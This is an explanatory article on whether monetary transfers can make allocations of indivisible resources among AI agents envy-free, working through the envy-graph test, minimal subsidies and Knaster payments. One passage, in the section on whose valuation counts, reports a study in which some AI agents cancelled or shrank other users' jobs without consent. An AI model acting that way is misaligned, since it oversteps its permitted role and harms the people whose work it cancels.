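# Side payments and envy: can transfers make an allocation among AI agents envy-free?

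## What is being divided, and why can someone always be left envious?

Fair division is the study, within economics and computer science, of how to share things among parties who value them differently. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster began it in the 1940s, and most of the classic work concerns resources that can be cut anywhere, such as a cake or a plot of land. Under mild assumptions, such resources can always be divided so that nobody prefers another's share. But a house, a place on a course or a particular machine in a data centre must go to one party whole, and the others may have good reason to wish they had it. An old remedy is for whoever takes the house to pay the others some money. The question here is to what extent this remedy works when the parties are AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that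 uses tools to carry out tasks on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

Such agents already compete for scarce resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) lists real cases such as computing clusters, the merge queues through which code changes enter a shared repository, and group food orders on DoorDash. In one of its simulated scenarios, four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, each hand a set of overnight jobs to an agent. The 92 jobs need 288 million output tokens (the units of text that a language model produces), but the four share a budget of 100 million, so most of the work will not get done and at least one researcher will lose out.

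Over 25 scenarios of this kind, teams of separate agents that could message one another reached 30% of the best achievable value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving everybody reached 64% and 32%, respectively. Much of the teams' shortfall seems to be a failure to coordinate (in the larger teams, many agents never acted at all). The experiment doesn't test transfers, because no agent could pay another, but it provides unusually concrete examples of what agents compete for and how much those things are worth.

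### Items, bundles and envy

There are *n* agents and *m* indivisible items to divide among them. A bundle is any set of items, including the empty set. An allocation gives each agent one bundle, with no item in two bundles, and it is complete if no item is left over. We have to require completeness because giving nobody anything trivially avoids envy, as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*.

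Each agent *i* has a valuation *v<sub>i</sub>*, a function that gives the agent's monetary value for every possible bundle. The empty bundle is worth zero. Since *m* items form 2<sup>*m*</sup> bundles, a valuation over twenty items assigns more than a million values, which is one reason theorists like valuations with a simple structure.

An allocation *A* is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's bundle, judged by its own valuation:

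*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) for every pair of agents *i* and *j*.

Economists usually credit this test to Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967. Thomson notes in *Fair Allocation Rules* that Jan Tinbergen had discussed it earlier, after conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest.

The test for envy involves no feeling, although in ordinary speech "envy" means a painful feeling about somebody else's good fortune. Thomson remarks that a drier name, such as "robustness under permutations", might be more accurate, and keeps "envy" only because the literature does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* make the same distinction, since a person can prefer someone else's bundle without envying it. The test needs only a valuation and two bundles to compare, so it applies to software as readily as to an heir, whether or not software has an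 inner life.

Suppose two agents want the same machine, which is worth 10 to the first and 6 to the second. Every complete allocation gives the machine to one agent and nothing to the other, who would prefer the machine. This holds for any positive values, so an envy-free complete allocation need not exist.

Unavoidable envy is partly a result of having too few items. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) cites a count of the problems that people submitted to Spliddit, a public website for fair division. Over 70% had an envy-free allocation, rising to 93% among those with at least three times as many items as agents. *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2018) studies agents who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, with each value drawn independently at random. If the number of items is a multiple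 of the number of agents, two items per agent are enough to make an envy-free allocation very likely in large problems. If it is not close to a multiple, even somewhat more items per agent are not enough.

The newest result doesn't assume that an agent's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for the individual items. *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations* (Benadè, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which each agent starts with an arbitrary valuation, and the items' roles in that valuation are then shuffled at random, separately for each agent. It settled the case of two agents. *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations* (Manurangsi, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of agents, if the items can be divided evenly among them, the probability that an envy-free allocation exists approaches 1 as the number of items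 grows.

This is reassuring in principle, but it is little help to anyone dividing up a cluster. The proof bounds the failure probability by 30*n*²/*m*<sup>1/180</sup>, which for three agents drops below one only when there are more than 10<sup>437</sup> items. Manurangsi did not try to optimise the exponent, so far fewer items are surely enough. The separate shuffles are a bigger problem, because they leave agents with no shared view of which items are good, whereas users of a cluster mostly want the same fast machines. Envy is hard to avoid when items are few and tastes are similar, and computing resources often come in a few large blocks that everybody wants.

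Even determining whether an envy-free allocation exists can be hard. When two agents have identical valuations and a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, an envy-free allocation exists only if the items can be split into two groups of equal value. Deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-complete problem, and no known method is fast on every instance.

### Four kinds of valuation

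The overnight jobs in *Worse Together* illustrate three of the four kinds, if we treat permission to run one job as an item and ignore the weight the researchers attached to each user's priority.

Nadia has 40 independent test jobs, worth 0.4 each, so ten of them are together worth 4 and twenty are worth 8. Her valuation is additive, meaning a bundle *S* is worth the sum of the values of its items, *v*(*S*) = Σ *v*({*j*}) over *j* in *S*.

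Viktor has ten experimental runs for a paper, and each one adds less than the one before. The first is worth 2.6, the second 2.0, the third 1.7, and so on down to 0.15 for the tenth. The first three together give him 6.3 of a possible 10. His valuation is submodular, meaning that an item adds no more value to a bundle than to any smaller bundle contained in it. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, point out that most of microeconomic theory assumes consumers value goods this way.

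Rosa's job has two stages, worth 12 each, and the second cannot start until the first has finished. Permission to run the first stage alone is worth 12 to her, permission to run the second alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 24. Her valuation is superadditive: for any two bundles *S* and *T* with no item in common,

*v*(*S* ∪ *T*) ≥ *v*(*S*) + *v*(*T*).

A starker case is a model too large for one machine's memory, where two machines might be worth 10 together and nothing apart. Such complements are common in computing, which is why superadditive valuations get so much attention below. Additive valuations are superadditive too, because they meet the condition with equality, and they are the only superadditive valuations that are also submodular.

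General monotone valuations are the widest of the four classes, requiring only that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. Suppose one machine is worth 3 to an agent and two are worth 4, because its job hardly benefits from the second. A software licence is worth nothing alone, but either machine with the licence is worth 8, and all three items together are worth 9. The valuation is not superadditive, because the two machines together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. It is not submodular either, because the licence adds 5 to the value of one machine but nothing to an empty bundle. Many real workloads probably produce valuations like this, and results that require superadditivity do not cover them.

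### Adding money

To say anything about payments one has to say how agents weigh money against items. The usual assumption is quasilinear utility: an agent's utility is the value of its bundle plus the money it receives, or minus the money it pays. If *t<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s transfer, positive when it receives and negative when it pays, then its utility is *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>*. An agent now compares whole packages, and the outcome is envy-free if

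*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *t<sub>j</sub>* for every pair *i* and *j*.

The assumption means that an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent whatever it already holds, and that there is no limit on what an agent can pay. This is harmless for a company's agent moving small sums, but it may be false for the agent of a student with fifty dollars of credit.

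The single machine is worth 10 to one agent and 6 to the other. If the first agent gets the machine and pays the second 4, the first has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6 and values the second's package at 4. The second has a utility of 4 and values the first's package at 6 − 4 = 2. Neither envies the other, and the same is true for any payment from 3 to 5. Payments cannot make every allocation envy-free, but there is an exact test for which ones they can.

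In that example the money came from inside the group, so the transfers sum to zero and are called balanced. *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (2026) instead studies subsidies, which are non-negative payments to agents from an outside budget. With a subsidy, the first agent keeps the machine and pays nothing, and a funder gives the second agent anything from 6 to 10. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Mixed Fair Division* that one can treat a subsidy as a divisible good, but that it is money added to make the division exactly fair, whereas other divisible goods are part of the fixed stock being divided.

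The two arrangements are closely related, because adding the same sum to every agent's transfer doesn't change how any agent compares its share with another's. Aziz (2020), in *Achieving Envy-freeness and Equitability with Monetary Transfers*, uses this to turn balanced transfers into subsidies by adding the largest payment any agent makes to everyone's transfer. This always works, but the subsidy can be larger than necessary. Here, transfers of −4 and +4 become 0 and 8, although 6 would have been enough for the second agent.

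### Two items and three agents

One small example will serve from here on. Two items, *a* and *b*, go to three AI agents with these valuations:

| | {*a*} | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

For example, the items could be two machines, *a* and *b*. Agent 1's job barely runs on one machine but runs well on both. Agent 2's job suits machine *a*, and agent 3's suits machine *b*.

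With two items, there is only one split to check for superadditivity. Agent 1 values the pair at 12 and the items separately at 2 + 2 = 4. The corresponding totals are 7 and 6 for agent 2, and 6 and 5 for agent 3. All three valuations are therefore superadditive.

Each item can go to any of three agents, so there are nine complete allocations. The table lists each one with its welfare (the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles) and the envy that remains.

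| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Welfare | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | nothing | nothing | 12 | 2 envies 1 by 7; 3 envies 1 by 6 |
| nothing | *a*, *b* | nothing | 7 | 1 envies 2 by 12; 3 envies 2 by 6 |
| nothing | nothing | *a*, *b* | 6 | 1 envies 3 by 12; 2 envies 3 by 7 |
| *a* | *b* | nothing | 3 | 2 envies 1 by 4; 3 envies 1 by 1 and 2 by 4 |
| *b* | *a* | nothing | 7 | 3 envies 1 by 4 and 2 by 1 |
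| *a* | nothing | *b* | 6 | 2 envies 1 by 5 and 3 by 1 |
| *b* | nothing | *a* | 3 | 2 envies 1 by 1 and 3 by 5; 3 envies 1 by 3 |
| nothing | *a* | *b* | 9 | 1 envies 2 by 2 and 3 by 2 |
| nothing | *b* | *a* | 2 | 1 envies 2 by 2 and 3 by 2; 2 envies 3 by 4; 3 envies 2 by 3 |

Some agent is envious in every row of the table. With two items and three agents, someone always gets nothing, and that agent envies whoever got an item because every agent puts a positive value on every item. The maximum-welfare allocation, the one with the largest sum, gives both items to agent 1 and leaves the other two agents envious by 7 and 6. Envy is mildest when agents 2 and 3 each get the machine that suits them, but welfare is then 3 units below the maximum.

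### Whose valuation is it?

The example took its numbers as given. There is little doubt about whose valuation matters when the heir is human, but an AI agent's "valuation" can mean three things, and these can differ.

It can mean the principal's valuation, which is what the bundle is worth to the person the agent acts for. In *Worse Together*, Nadia tells her agent that her jobs are the evidence for an executive review on Monday, and Rosa tells hers that Friday would be fine. Neither gives a number. The researchers used numbers to score the results, but the agents never saw those numbers and had to infer priorities from a few sentences.

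It can also mean a programmed objective, a formula that a developer writes for the agent to maximise. The researchers' scoring rule would be such an objective if they had given it to the agents. Anyone with access to the code can read a programmed objective exactly, but it may still be wrong about what the principal wants. The scoring rule values Nadia's 40 jobs equally, yet in one of her scripted replies she says that the highest-numbered ones are the least informative to her and should be dropped first.

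It can also mean the preferences of the model itself, meaning stable tendencies to choose some outcomes over others that do not come from the principal's instructions. There are hints of these in an experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, who gave different models the same scenarios and requests. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. The principals were identical, so the difference must lie in the models, but it is much less clear whether it amounts to a preference. It could be a habit from training, or it could come from how the models interpreted the cluster's rules, which let any agent cancel any job. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models being compared, also judged what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check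 its judgements against human ones. How well such tendencies can be measured is discussed later.

The mathematics is the same for all three, since it needs only a function from bundles to money, but the result means something different in each case. If agent 1's value of 12 belongs to its principal, then a payment to agent 1 has to reach that principal's account. If the 12 comes from a programmed objective, money counts only if the formula has a term for it. If the 12 is a preference of the model, then quasilinear utility requires the model to care about money in its own right, and a deposit in its principal's account may do nothing for it. The number of distinct valuations can also change. Two copies of one model might work for Nadia and Rosa, whose valuations are very different, while the copies' own preferences, if they have any, are presumably much alike. An allocation could leave one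 of the copies envious even though neither principal would want to swap bundles, or leave a principal envious even though neither copy is.

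## When can payments remove the envy from an allocation?

Payments can make an allocation envy-free exactly when giving the same bundles to different agents would not raise the total value. Halpern and Shah (2019) proved this for additive valuations in *Fair Division with Subsidy*, and the same proof works for all other valuations. In the running example, two of the nine allocations meet this condition: the one that gives both machines to agent 1, and the one that gives *a* to agent 2 and *b* to agent 3. No payments, however large, can remove the envy from the other seven.

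### Why the test works

The proof uses an envy graph, which has an arrow from each agent to each other agent. The arrow from *i* to *j* has the weight

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) − *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*),

which is how much more *i* values *j*'s bundle than its own. The weight is negative if *i* prefers its own bundle. A path follows arrows from agent to agent, a cycle is a path that returns to its start, and the weight of a path or cycle is the sum of the weights along it. When agent 1 has both machines, the weights are:

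| Arrow from | to agent 1 | to agent 2 | to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 0 | |

For any allocation *A*, the following statements are equivalent:

- *A* is envy-freeable, meaning that some set of payments removes all the envy.
- No reshuffling of *A*'s bundles among the agents raises the total value.
- No cycle in the envy graph has positive weight.

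Suppose that transfers *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>n</sub>* remove all the envy. Then *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *t<sub>j</sub>* for every pair of agents, which rearranges to *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) − *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *t<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>j</sub>*. Now reshuffle the bundles in any way, so that each agent *i* gets the bundle that belonged to agent σ(*i*). Adding up the inequalities for all agents gives

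Σ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A*<sub>σ(*i*)</sub>) − Σ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ Σ *t<sub>i</sub>* − Σ *t*<sub>σ(*i*)</sub> = 0.

The right-hand side is zero because both sums contain the same transfers in a different order. So no reshuffling raises the total value.

Suppose next that no reshuffling raises the total value, and pick any cycle in the envy graph. Let each agent on the cycle take the bundle of the agent its arrow points to, while everyone else keeps what they have. This reshuffling changes the total value by exactly the weight of the cycle, so the weight cannot be positive.

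Finally, suppose that no cycle has positive weight. Let ℓ(*i*) be the weight of the heaviest path that starts at agent *i*, where staying put counts as a path of weight zero. This number is finite because going round a cycle never adds weight. Pay each agent ℓ(*i*). One way to leave *i* is to step to *j* and then follow the heaviest path from there, so ℓ(*i*) ≥ *w*(*i*, *j*) + ℓ(*j*). Writing out the weight turns this into

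*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + ℓ(*i*) ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + ℓ(*j*),

so *i* does not envy *j*, and the circle of implications is complete.

As Aziz points out, the argument can treat each bundle as a single item, so the result holds for any class of valuations, superadditive or not. The values don't have to be positive either. Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*, rely on the result for mixtures of things agents want and tasks they would rather avoid.

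Payments may be unable to remove envy even when no two agents could raise their joint value by swapping items. Suppose three agents sit in a circle with one item each, and each values its own item at 2, the next agent's at 3 and the remaining one at 0. Any two agents who swap lower their joint value from 4 to 3, so agents that bargain only in pairs could get stuck with this allocation. But if every agent takes the next agent's item, the total rises from 6 to 9. Payments can't remove the envy from the original allocation, because each agent would have to receive at least 1 more than the next, which is impossible around a circle.

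### The smallest payments

The weights of the heaviest paths are also the smallest subsidies that remove the envy. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>* be any subsidies that remove the envy, and follow the heaviest path from agent *i* to its last agent, *k*. For each arrow on the path, the tail agent's subsidy minus the head agent's subsidy must be at least the arrow's weight. When we add these differences, the subsidies in the middle cancel, leaving *p<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>k</sub>* ≥ ℓ(*i*). Subsidies are never negative, so *p<sub>i</sub>* ≥ ℓ(*i*).

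This bound holds for every agent, and paying each agent *i* exactly ℓ(*i*) meets all the bounds at once, so a funder never has to choose whose subsidy to cut to reduce the total. At least one agent receives nothing, because if everyone received a subsidy, the funder could reduce every subsidy by the same small amount without creating envy, and the subsidies would not have been the smallest possible.

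When agent 1 has both machines, the smallest subsidies are 0, 7 and 7. Agent 2 needs 7 because it values the pair of machines at 7. Agent 3 values the pair at only 6, so 6 would be enough to stop it envying agent 1. But it would then envy agent 2, which also holds no machine and has 7 in cash. In the graph, the direct arrow from 3 to 1 weighs 6, while the path from 3 through 2 to 1 weighs 0 + 7 = 7.

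Halpern and Shah compute these paths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Flipping the sign of every weight turns the heaviest path into the shortest. The algorithm starts from a table of direct paths, then allows paths to pass through agent 1, then also through agent 2, and so on, replacing an entry whenever a detour is better. In the example, the only replacement comes when paths may pass through agent 2, which raises the best weight from agent 3 to agent 1 from 6 to 7. If the algorithm finds a path of positive weight from an agent back to itself, the allocation is not envy-freeable, so the same computation tests the allocation and sets the payments.

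The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of agents, which is manageable even for a thousand agents. The calculation needs only each agent's value for each of the *n* bundles handed out. With three agents and twenty items, that is nine numbers, compared with more than three million in the full valuations.

A funder may also want to limit the subsidy to any one agent. According to *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* (2021), subsidies of at most *q* per agent can remove the envy exactly when the envy graph has no positive cycle and no path heavier than *q*. In the example, the smallest such limit is 7.

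To do without a funder, we can subtract the average subsidy from each agent's subsidy. The average of 0, 7 and 7 is 14/3, so agent 1 pays 14/3 (about 4.67) and the other two receive 7/3 each. Agent 2 is indifferent between its own package and agent 1's, which it values at 7 − 14/3 = 7/3. Halpern and Shah note that transfers found this way minimize the largest payment by any agent. In this example, if no agent paid more than *M*, we could add *M* to everyone's transfer and get subsidies totalling 3*M*. These can't total less than 14, so *M* is at least 14/3.

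Agent 1 could also pay more. Agents 2 and 3 both hold nothing, so they must receive equal amounts, and agent 1 starts to envy them only when it pays more than 8 in total. Any payment from 14/3 to 8 is therefore envy-free, which leaves much undecided about who gains most. If agent 1 pays 14/3, it has a utility of 22/3 and the others have 7/3 each. If it pays 8, all three have 4, which is what Knaster payments (balanced transfers that give everyone an equal share of total welfare) would produce.

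### Which allocations pass

A maximum-welfare allocation always passes the test, because reshuffling its bundles gives another allocation, and no allocation has a higher total value. Since there are finitely many allocations, at least one has the highest total value, so with quasilinear utility there is always an allocation that payments can make envy-free. This doesn't require superadditivity. Lahiri (2008), in *Envy-free solutions, Non-linear equilibrium and Egalitarian-equivalence for the Package Assignment Problem*, gives a version with balanced transfers and goods that may be worth more together than apart, and credits the proof to earlier work by Aragones and Moulin.

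Giving both items to agent 3 fails the test. Agent 1 values the pair at 12, so it will envy agent 3 unless it receives at least 12 more than agent 3 does. But agent 3 values the pair at only 6, so it will envy agent 1 if agent 1 receives over 6 more than it does. No payments can satisfy both agents, and the cycle from 1 to 3 and back has weight 12 − 6 = 6. Giving the pair to agent 1 instead would raise the total value from 6 to 12.

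The test compares only allocations made from the same bundles, so an allocation can pass without having the highest welfare. When agent 2 has *a* and agent 3 has *b*, welfare is 9. No other assignment of those two single machines does better, although giving both to agent 1 would yield 12. A funder can make the first allocation envy-free by paying agent 1 a subsidy of 2, whereas the maximum-welfare allocation requires 14. A funder who wants to spend as little as possible would therefore choose the allocation with lower welfare. That choice loses 3 units of welfare that nobody receives, whereas the 14 would go to agents 2 and 3, although somebody would have to provide it.

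Finding a maximum-welfare allocation is easy when valuations are additive, because each item goes to the agent who values it most. With complements there may be no such shortcut, and three agents can share twenty items in about 3.5 billion ways. It is still easy to find some envy-freeable allocation. One can divide the items into any bundles and then match the bundles to agents so that the total value is as high as possible, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* (2019) uses this step for arbitrary monotone valuations. *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations* (2026) concludes from it that the main issue is the size of the subsidies, since an envy-freeable allocation always exists. That seems right about envy, but the matching can't improve badly chosen bundles. If the two machines start in different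 bundles, no matching can give agent 1 its value of 12.

### From one room each to bundles

Economists first proved results of this kind for cases where each person takes exactly one thing. An everyday example is rent division, where friends moving into a flat decide who gets which room and how much rent each pays. Svensson (1983), in *Large Indivisibles*, proved that fair allocations exist in a setting with equal numbers of people and indivisible objects and a fixed amount of a divisible good. Maskin (1987), in *On the Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, adapted methods that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had developed for markets in divisible goods. Alkan, Demange and Gale (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, allowed the numbers of people and objects to differ. Their objects could also be tasks, for which people were compensated from a fixed budget.

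In these models an envy-free allocation is always efficient, because the objects can be bundled in only one way. This is no longer true when one agent can take several items, as the allocation with welfare 9 shows.

A proof that suitable payments exist doesn't necessarily provide a quick way to find them. Klijn (1997), in *Envy-free Allocations of Indivisible Objects*, describes two early methods that find them quickly. Aragones's method starts from an efficient allocation and uses the heaviest paths of envy, while Klijn's own, published in a journal in 2000, can start from any allocation. If an envious agent lies on a cycle in which everyone likes the next agent's package at least as much as their own, Klijn's method gives each agent on the cycle the next agent's package. Otherwise the method moves money from the envied side to the envious side until the envy disappears or such a cycle forms.

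Suppose agent 3 starts with both machines, the allocation that no payments can repair. Agents 1 and 2 both envy agent 3, so it begins to pay them equal amounts. Once it has paid 4 in total, its utility is 6 − 4 = 2, and it is indifferent between its own package and agent 1's, which is now worth 2. The two agents swap packages. Agent 1 now has the machines and a transfer of −4, and agents 2 and 3 have 2 each. Agent 2 still envies agent 1, because 7 − 4 = 3 is more than 2. Agent 1 therefore pays another 2/3, split equally between the others, which removes the envy. The final transfers are −14/3, 7/3 and 7/3, the same as before.

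The two methods can produce different transfers for the same allocation of objects. In Klijn's example with six agents, one agent receives nothing under Klijn's transfers and pays 1 under those of Aragones.

*Bidding for envy-freeness* (Haake, Raith and Su, 2002) describes a procedure for any number of items that people can carry out without a computer. It starts with a maximum-welfare allocation and charges each agent the full value of their own bundle, so every agent has a utility of zero. The money goes into a pool, which is used to compensate envious agents in a set order. Any money left can be split equally among all the agents.

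Suppose two agents must take one machine each. The first values the fast machine at 10 and the slow one at 6, and the second values them at 7 and 4. Total value is highest when the first agent gets the fast machine. Each agent pays into a pool what its own machine is worth to it, so the first pays 10 and the second pays 4. The first agent now envies the second, because the slow machine is worth 6 to it and costs only 4. A refund of 2 to the first agent removes this envy. The agents then split the remaining 12 equally, so the first agent has paid the second a net 2.

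In the running example, agent 1 would put 12 into the pool and nobody would be envious, because agents 2 and 3 value the pair at less than 12. Splitting the pool equally leaves agent 1 paying 8 and the others receiving 4 each, which is at the generous end of the envy-free range. Haake and colleagues proved that their procedure removes the envy with as little money as possible, given that it starts from full-value charges. If a funder had to cover everything, raising all three transfers by 8 would give subsidies of 0, 12 and 12, for a total of 24, compared with the 14 found from the heaviest paths. Halpern and Shah make this comparison in general terms. They were also the first to study how the outside money needed grows with the numbers of agents and items, and they looked for ways to bundle the items that keep it small.

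### When agents value money differently or cannot pay

The proof depends on quasilinear utility because the transfers cancel only if a dollar changes every agent's utility by the same amount.

If money matters more to one agent than to another by a constant factor, such as two, we can still state both valuations in dollars and use the same test. But "total value" then means total willingness to pay, which doesn't measure need. An envy-freeable allocation may therefore give a bundle to an agent with a rich principal even though a poorer principal needs it more urgently.

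Payments can also work when utility is not linear in money. Klijn observes that his method still works if each agent's utility is the value of its object plus *g*(*x*), where *x* is its money and *g* is a continuous, increasing function that all agents share and that has no upper or lower limit. In practice, *g* may have an upper or a lower limit. For example, the value of computing credits that expire at the end of the month has an upper limit, because an agent can use only so many. If credits beyond 5 were useless to agent 2, no subsidy could make up for the pair of machines it values at 7, although charging agent 1 a further 2 would. In the extreme case, a model would place no value on money at all.

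When agents can take several items and their preferences over bundles and money can take any form, there may be no outcome that is both envy-free and efficient, however much money is available. Halpern and Shah cite this result from Meertens, Potters and Reijnierse (2002). When each agent gets one object, such outcomes exist for a wider range of preferences, and Svensson's proof does not need quasilinear utility.

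Payments most commonly fail to remove envy when an agent can't pay enough. Suppose agent 1 has only 4 to spend. If it takes both machines and pays 4, the others receive 2 each, and agent 2, who values the machines at 7, prefers agent 1's package by 3 to 2. Without outside money, the only envy-free outcomes give *a* to agent 2 and *b* to agent 3, for instance with each paying 2/3 to agent 1. Welfare falls from 12 to 9 because agent 1 is 2/3 short of the payment needed. A funder could restore the better allocation by contributing 2, with agent 1 paying 4 and the others receiving 3 each. In other cases, no assignment is envy-free. If a single machine is worth 10 to each of two agents and neither can pay more than 3, the agent without the machine has at most 3 in cash and prefers the other's package, which it values at 7.

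## What changes when items are worth more together than apart?

Payments can remove envy from a maximum-welfare allocation whether or not valuations are superadditive. When valuations are superadditive, payments can also make the outcome equitable, meaning that every agent ends up with the same utility by its own valuation. The guarantee then extends to agents with unequal claims, for whom payments cannot always remove envy without superadditivity.

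Payments also matter most when items are complements. Without payments, theorists often settle for a weaker standard, which allows one agent to envy another only if removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) proves that meeting even this standard can mean losing almost all of the welfare. In a small version of its example, three agents divide three identical machines. Each agent values one machine at 0.01, two at 0.505 and three at 1. If any agent holds two or more machines, another holds none and would still envy that agent if one of those machines were removed. So each agent must get one machine, and total welfare is 0.03 instead of 1. With payments, one agent can take all three machines and pay each of the others 1/3. Everyone then has a utility of 1/3, and nobody is envious.

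### Who holds each bundle

The results for superadditive valuations rest on a simple lemma. In a maximum-welfare allocation *A*, no agent values a bundle more than its holder does:

*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) ≥ *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) for every pair of agents *i* and *j*.

To see why, suppose that *j* values *i*'s bundle more than *i* does, and let *i* give the whole bundle to *j*. Agent *i* loses *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*). Agent *j* then holds both bundles, which by superadditivity are worth at least *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) to it, so it gains at least *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*). The gain exceeds the loss, so total welfare rises, which is impossible if the original allocation maximized welfare.

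In the running example, agent 1 holds both machines and values them most, and the other two bundles are empty.

The proof needs superadditivity because *j* may already hold something that makes the new bundle less useful. Suppose two agents share two identical machines. One machine is worth 10 to the first agent and 9 to the second, and a second machine adds nothing for either. Welfare is highest, at 19, when each gets one. The first agent values the other's machine at 10, more than the holder's 9, but would gain nothing from receiving it because it already has a machine.

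### Equal utility for everyone

Let *W* be the welfare of the allocation. Knaster payments give each agent the transfer

*t<sub>i</sub>* = *W*/*n* − *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*).

An agent whose bundle is worth more than an equal share of *W* pays the difference, and an agent whose bundle is worth less receives it. The transfers sum to *W* − *W* = 0, so they are balanced. Every agent has a utility of exactly *W*/*n*, so the outcome is equitable. Agent *i* values *j*'s package at

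*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *W*/*n* − *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*),

which the lemma limits to *W*/*n*, so nobody is envious. This is Aziz's main result: with superadditive valuations, one formula makes any maximum-welfare allocation envy-free, equitable and balanced. The payments themselves go back to Knaster in 1946, and Raith had studied them for two agents with additive valuations.

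In the running example, the formula gives the payments at the top of the envy-free range. Agent 1 pays 8, the others receive 4 each, and everyone has a utility of 4.

The payments also guarantee each agent at least an *n*th of its own value for all the items together, a standard that Steinhaus popularised in the 1940s. One possible allocation gives everything to a single agent, so *W* is at least as large as any agent's value for the whole set. Agent 1 gets 4, exactly a third of its 12, and agent 2 also gets 4, which is more than a third of its 7 (about 2.33).

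Whether fairness requires equal utilities is debatable. Agent 3 ends up with two thirds of what both machines together would be worth to it, and agent 1 with one third, although agent 1 puts them to their best use. Envy-freeness alone would let agent 1 pay as little as 14/3. Someone who thinks agent 1 should keep more of the value it creates can reject equitability and still require envy-freeness.

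Payments can make any allocation equitable by raising every agent's utility to that of the best-off agent, but the result may not be envy-free. When all utilities are equal, agent *i* envies agent *j* exactly when *i* values *j*'s bundle more than *j* does. So for any valuations, superadditive or not, payments can make an allocation both envy-free and equitable if and only if no agent values a bundle more than its holder does.

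An example from Aziz shows how this can fail even when valuations are additive. Agent 1 holds *a* and agent 2 holds *b*. Agent 1 values *a* at 200 and *b* at 100, while agent 2 values them at 2 and 1. Swapping the items would lower the total value, so payments can remove the envy. But equal utilities require agent 2 to receive 199 more than agent 1, and agent 1 would then prefer agent 2's package by 299 to 200. The failure arises because agent 2 holds *b* but values it at only 1, while agent 1 values it at 100.

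### Merging bundles

Since a maximum-welfare allocation can be hard to find, Aziz works with a weaker condition. An allocation is transfer-stable if no agent could take over another's entire bundle and raise the combined value of the two:

*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>* ∪ *A<sub>j</sub>*) ≤ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) for every pair *i* and *j*.

If valuations are superadditive, the left-hand side is at least *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*). Cancelling *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) gives *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) ≤ *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*), which is the lemma's conclusion, so Knaster payments work here too.

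Transfer-stability is also necessary for an outcome to be both envy-free and equitable when valuations are additive, but not when items are complements. In another of Aziz's examples, agent 1 values the pair {*a*, *b*} at 100, all three items at 120 and every other bundle at nothing, while agent 2 values any bundle containing *c* at 10. If agent 1 has *a* and *b* and agent 2 has *c*, welfare is 110. Giving *c* to agent 1 would raise welfare to 120, so the allocation is not transfer-stable. Yet a payment of 45 from agent 1 to agent 2 gives each a utility of 55 and leaves neither envious.

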